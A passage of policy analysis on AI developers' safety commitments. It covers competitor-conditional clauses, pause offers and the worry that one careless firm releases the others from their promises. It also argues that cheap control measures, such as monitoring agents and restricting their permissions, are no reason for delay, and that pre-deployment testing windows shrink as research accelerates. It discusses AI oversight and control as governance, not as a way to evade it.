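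Companies increasingly write this concern into their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and OpenAI has its marginal-risk clause. Both companies have also endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers depend on other companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

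The institute's reviewers fear that letting developers relax their safeguards when a rival does encourages a race to the bottom. One careless company can then release all the others from their promises. Such conditions are defensible for a long halt, because a company that stopped alone for a year might achieve very little. But they are a poor excuse for refusing measures that would hardly slow a company down, such as monitoring agents, restricting their permissions and telling a government how staff use a model.

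Testing before internal use falls somewhere in between. The longest continuous access that OpenAI gave an outside tester before release was two to three weeks. When a model generation took 20 weeks, waiting three weeks before letting staff use a new model would have taken up about 15% of that time. If automated research cut a generation to four weeks, the same wait would take up 75%. The pressure to skip the tests would therefore be greatest when a model was speeding up research the most. To keep testing first, a company would need to prepare much faster tests before then or accept sometimes having to wait.
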